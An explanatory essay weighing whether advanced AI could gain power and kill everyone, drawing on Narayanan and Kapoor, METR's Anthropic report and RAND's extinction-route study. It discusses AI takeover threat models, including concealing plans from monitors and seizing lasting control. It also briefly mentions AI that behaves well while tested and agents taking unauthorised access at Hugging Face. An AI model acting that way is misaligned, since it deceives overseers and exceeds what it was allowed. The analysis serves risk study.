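Even an AI system with the worst possible goals would need the power to carry them out. It would have to become far more capable than people, or at least very hard for them to stop, and then be able to kill 8.3 billion people spread across every continent. Many sceptics doubt that AI will become that powerful, while others doubt that even a superintelligence could kill everyone.

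### Intelligence is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made probably the best case against the first step in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They think of power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People have much the same brains as their ancestors 10,000 years ago but can do far more, because they have better tools and more knowledge. So an AI system would be competing with teams of people equipped with computers and other AI systems, rather than with unaided human brains.

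Narayanan and Kapoor also separate inventing a technology from putting it to use. Factory owners could buy electric motors before 1900, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Hospitals and banks have even more reason to be slow, because their mistakes can kill or ruin people. An AI system has little power, however clever it is, if nobody puts it in charge of anything important. Organisations tend to hand over important work only to systems that have done well at smaller jobs. A machine that misread its instructions as badly as Stuart Russell's imaginary cancer researcher should fail at those jobs long before anyone let it run a drug trial.

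This is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could become all-powerful just by thinking. It is weaker against a system that recognises when people are testing it and behaves well until the stakes are higher. Such a system might also take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The comparison with teams favours people only while they contribute something the AI cannot. If an AI is better than a general at every part of the job, a general advised by an AI would struggle against an AI acting alone.

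Slow adoption is least likely at AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but an AI company can give its engineers a new model as soon as training ends. If AI systems became good enough at AI research, they could improve a great deal before most of the economy had adopted an earlier version.

### Improving the parts

Klainerman doubts that this would turn into recursive self-improvement, though he accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites the software of its programming agent and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. People set the objectives for these systems and decide what counts as success, though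 they do not have to approve every change. Klainerman considers such systems radically different from a process that sustains its own improvement.

He compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals. Scientists have worked on this for about seventy years and can make many of the components, but nobody has assembled a living cell from scratch. Reactions that work on their own may fail when combined.

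The comparison is too hard on AI, because half a cell does not help chemists build the other half, whereas a half-automated laboratory makes its researchers faster. Suppose AI does a share p of the research work k times as fast as before and leaves the rest at its old speed. The whole project then goes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

times as fast. If AI did half the work instantly, research would go twice as fast, and if it did 90% instantly, ten times as fast. Klainerman could still truthfully say that the process was not self-sustaining, but society would have a tenth of the time to prepare for the results. The formula supports him in another way, though. If people had to do one essential tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good AI became at everything else.

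Klainerman thinks people will remain essential for the foreseeable future. He argues that human creativity draws on taste, intuition, moral sense and the experience of living in a body, and he doubts these can be reduced to calculation. Present systems get better at objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective would lead a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

This appeal to human faculties could be called anthropocentric, because it treats the way people make discoveries as the standard for any mind. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without having his intuition, and a machine could likewise invent a better training method without ever having felt hunger. Evolution had no imagination and no concept of relativity, yet it produced brains that could discover relativity. Klainerman might not accept this example, since he believes that reality extends beyond the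 physical world and that the mind explores it. But he can make his case without that belief by pointing out that people still supply the most important ideas in AI research, a claim others can check.

Mathematics may offer an early test. Klainerman says that AI does best with questions people have already formulated, and that proving a theorem matters less than finding the concepts that explain it. His own proof about the stability of black holes is well over 2,000 pages long, and no goal is more important to him than finding a shorter, more conceptual one. The commentator thezvi has since reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the result holds up, AI can also do some of the shortening,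 though the shorter proof may still explain very little.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published a report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw data about how the company trains its models and results from unreleased ones. They also conducted about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length.

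Using an index based on benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier speed.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports its uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

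Yet METR did not find a loop that runs without people. CNA adds that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant. Klainerman is right about the present, but his forecast looks less secure because METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

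In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model gave a more dramatic estimate, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects.

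Still, individuals could see a twelvefold gain while the company's research goes only about twice as fast. By the formula above, this would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

There is reason to be cautious about METR's own figure, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the acceleration also had other causes, which METR thinks were important in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found in April strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

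Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explains that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to look fast. But at least one person who worries about AI had expected a smaller speed-up. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

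### Will the pace keep rising?

Faster progress this year does not guarantee even faster progress next year, because discoveries may get harder to make. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months. The next is d times as hard, but researchers who have the improved system work s times as fast. It will then take

12 × d/s months.

| How much faster research gets (s) | How much harder the next step is (d) | Time for the next step | Result |
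|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 18 months | Progress slows down |
| 2 | 2 | 12 months | Progress stays steady |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 months | Progress speeds up |

If the last row also held for every later step, the next two steps would take about seven and five months. Good's intelligence explosion requires d/s to stay below 1 for many consecutive steps. It could happen while people still work in the laboratory, so the absence of a fully automatic loop is only limited reassurance. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously delay progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

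In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, wipes out humanity. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". An update that December moved the forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

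After METR's report, the group brought its latest forecast forward by five months. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, warned of disempowerment rather than extinction, writing that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months.

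Not everyone who shares the group's worries accepts its dates. Responding to the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the normal expectation. The 2034 and 2027 dates are for different milestones, so the forecast has not simply jumped by seven years. But it has moved later and then earlier as the apparent pace of progress changed, and a slow year would presumably push it back again.

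### Three routes to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill everyone if it became far more capable than people. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

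The RAND researchers tried to prove themselves wrong by analysing how an AI system might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and whether anyone would survive. They did not ask whether AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They analysed the scenarios on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) makes the work sound like a military exercise.

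The RAND team found nuclear war the least plausible route. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that RAND also concluded that strict safeguards prevent AI from starting such a war "at present", but that this could change if countries made AI part of their decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

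The RAND team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. It thought engineered diseases could probably be close to 100% lethal, and that the hardest part of killing everyone would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they realised what was happening. But in RAND's scenario, people oversaw and carried out the attack, rather than an AI system acting alone.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To produce that much gas, an AI system would have to organise a huge industrial effort without international monitors noticing, or at least without their stopping it.

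Vermeer's team identified four things a system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the danger, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to carry on after society had collapsed and nobody was left to maintain it.

The plan would fail if any of these capabilities were missing. The team expected every route to be immensely difficult. But they could not rule out extinction, because two of the routes were physically possible and somebody might build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

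The first requirement seems too strict. Dutch sailors did not set out to exterminate the dodo, and an AI system that took over land and changed the atmosphere for its own purposes might likewise kill everyone as a side effect. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing for a secret plot, which someone has to plan, but does not cover a system too powerful to need secrecy.

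### Would AI be limited to these routes?

The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would not have to choose from RAND's list. Vermeer's team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than itself. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against Kasparov cannot predict his moves but can predict that he will win.

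The chess comparison assumes that the AI system already has enough resources for its intelligence to make the difference, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Even Kasparov cannot win with only a king left on the board. A claim that AI would kill everyone in some way nobody can describe is also hard to evaluate. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in the Gulf News article. The same article quotes Jacob Coxon admitting that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

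RAND's list has the advantage that others can check and dispute its calculations, but an incomplete list cannot show that humanity is safe. A careful study in 1900 of how humanity might destroy itself would not have included nuclear weapons, because nobody knew how to release nuclear energy.

### Nearly everyone and everyone

Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The disease would have to kill about 99.99996% of people to leave fewer than 3,000.

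The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because they would be the people who lived furthest from everyone else or had hidden most successfully. Suppose there were 1,000 isolated groups and an attack had a 99% chance of killing each one, independently of the others. About ten groups would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be

0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 1 in 23,000.

This calculation is reassuring only if the groups' fates are independent. A remote island protects people from a disease better than from a planet that has become too hot to live on. Humanity can't always rely on its adaptability either. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, the Earth has been through cataclysms that might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

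### No need to do it at once

The Existential Risk Observatory's more important objection is that an AI system would not have to kill everyone in a single attack. Conquerors usually frighten people into submission. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. A system that had gained lasting control over humanity could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

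Suppose the 1,000 groups in the earlier example cannot grow or divide, and each has a 5% chance every year of being found and destroyed. After a century about six would be left, and after two centuries there would be only about a 3% chance that any had survived. A system that stayed in control that long could therefore kill everyone with methods far less deadly than the ones RAND looked for.

What happened later in the Netherlands supports the objection. Once the occupiers controlled the country, they murdered about three-quarters of its Jews, which they could not have done with a bombing raid. But thousands of others survived in hiding until Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. If an AI system controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to rescue the survivors.

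So the reply moves most of the difficulty to an earlier stage. The system would have to gain and keep control of the world, which would require much of what RAND listed, including power over physical systems and the ability to run them without people. It might not have to seize control if people had gradually handed over the economy and government.

Secure, lasting control would make it much easier for an AI system to kill everyone, but extinction would not be inevitable. People could no longer switch the system off, which would remove one of its main reasons to kill them. It might still take the land and energy they used, or act without regard for whether they lived. It could also leave them alone but permanently disempowered.

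Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction justifies shutting down AI development, because people would lose benefits they value to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous gases, improving the detection of pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and considers it irresponsible. Vermeer's proposals would make an attack harder, but they would do less against a system that already controlled the governments responsible for enforcing them.

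### Answers from outside the AI companies

In November 2026, WIRED magazine asked specialists outside the AI labs whether the world is going to end. According to a summary by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, most thought safeguards were not keeping up with the technology, but most of the dangers they described were less severe than extinction.

Two worried mainly about everyday life. Natalie Foster, who co-founded the Economic Security Project, cited a Stanford study that found employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 19% since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. She feared that new jobs would come without today's social protections, though she did not think whole professions were bound to disappear. John DeNero, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, has noticed students turning to AI sooner instead of working through problems themselves. He warned that a generation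 may never master basic academic ideas if education takes ten years to adapt.

Kapoor expected AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over cybersecurity specialists in the next few years, because defences take time to adapt. This fits his view of AI as a normal technology, since slow adoption can expose people to harm as well as protect them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was more worried about companies and countries racing for dominance. He wants the most advanced systems to develop more slowly so that society can prepare.

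The answers came from people with different expertise, including an education specialist who talked about students, so they are a poor guide to how likely specialists in general think extinction is. They are more useful on the particular dangers RAND studied. Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, warned that tools that help researchers plan experiments could also reduce the time and expertise needed to develop dangerous pathogens. This danger comes from people using AI and does not require a superintelligence.

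Heidy Khlaaf again complained that talk of extinction often lacks measurable evidence, but she also warned that using today's AI models to operate nuclear systems would be extremely unsafe and could cause catastrophic failures. RAND's relatively reassuring finding about nuclear war depends partly on governments keeping AI out of launch decisions. They could reverse that policy even if AI became no more intelligent.
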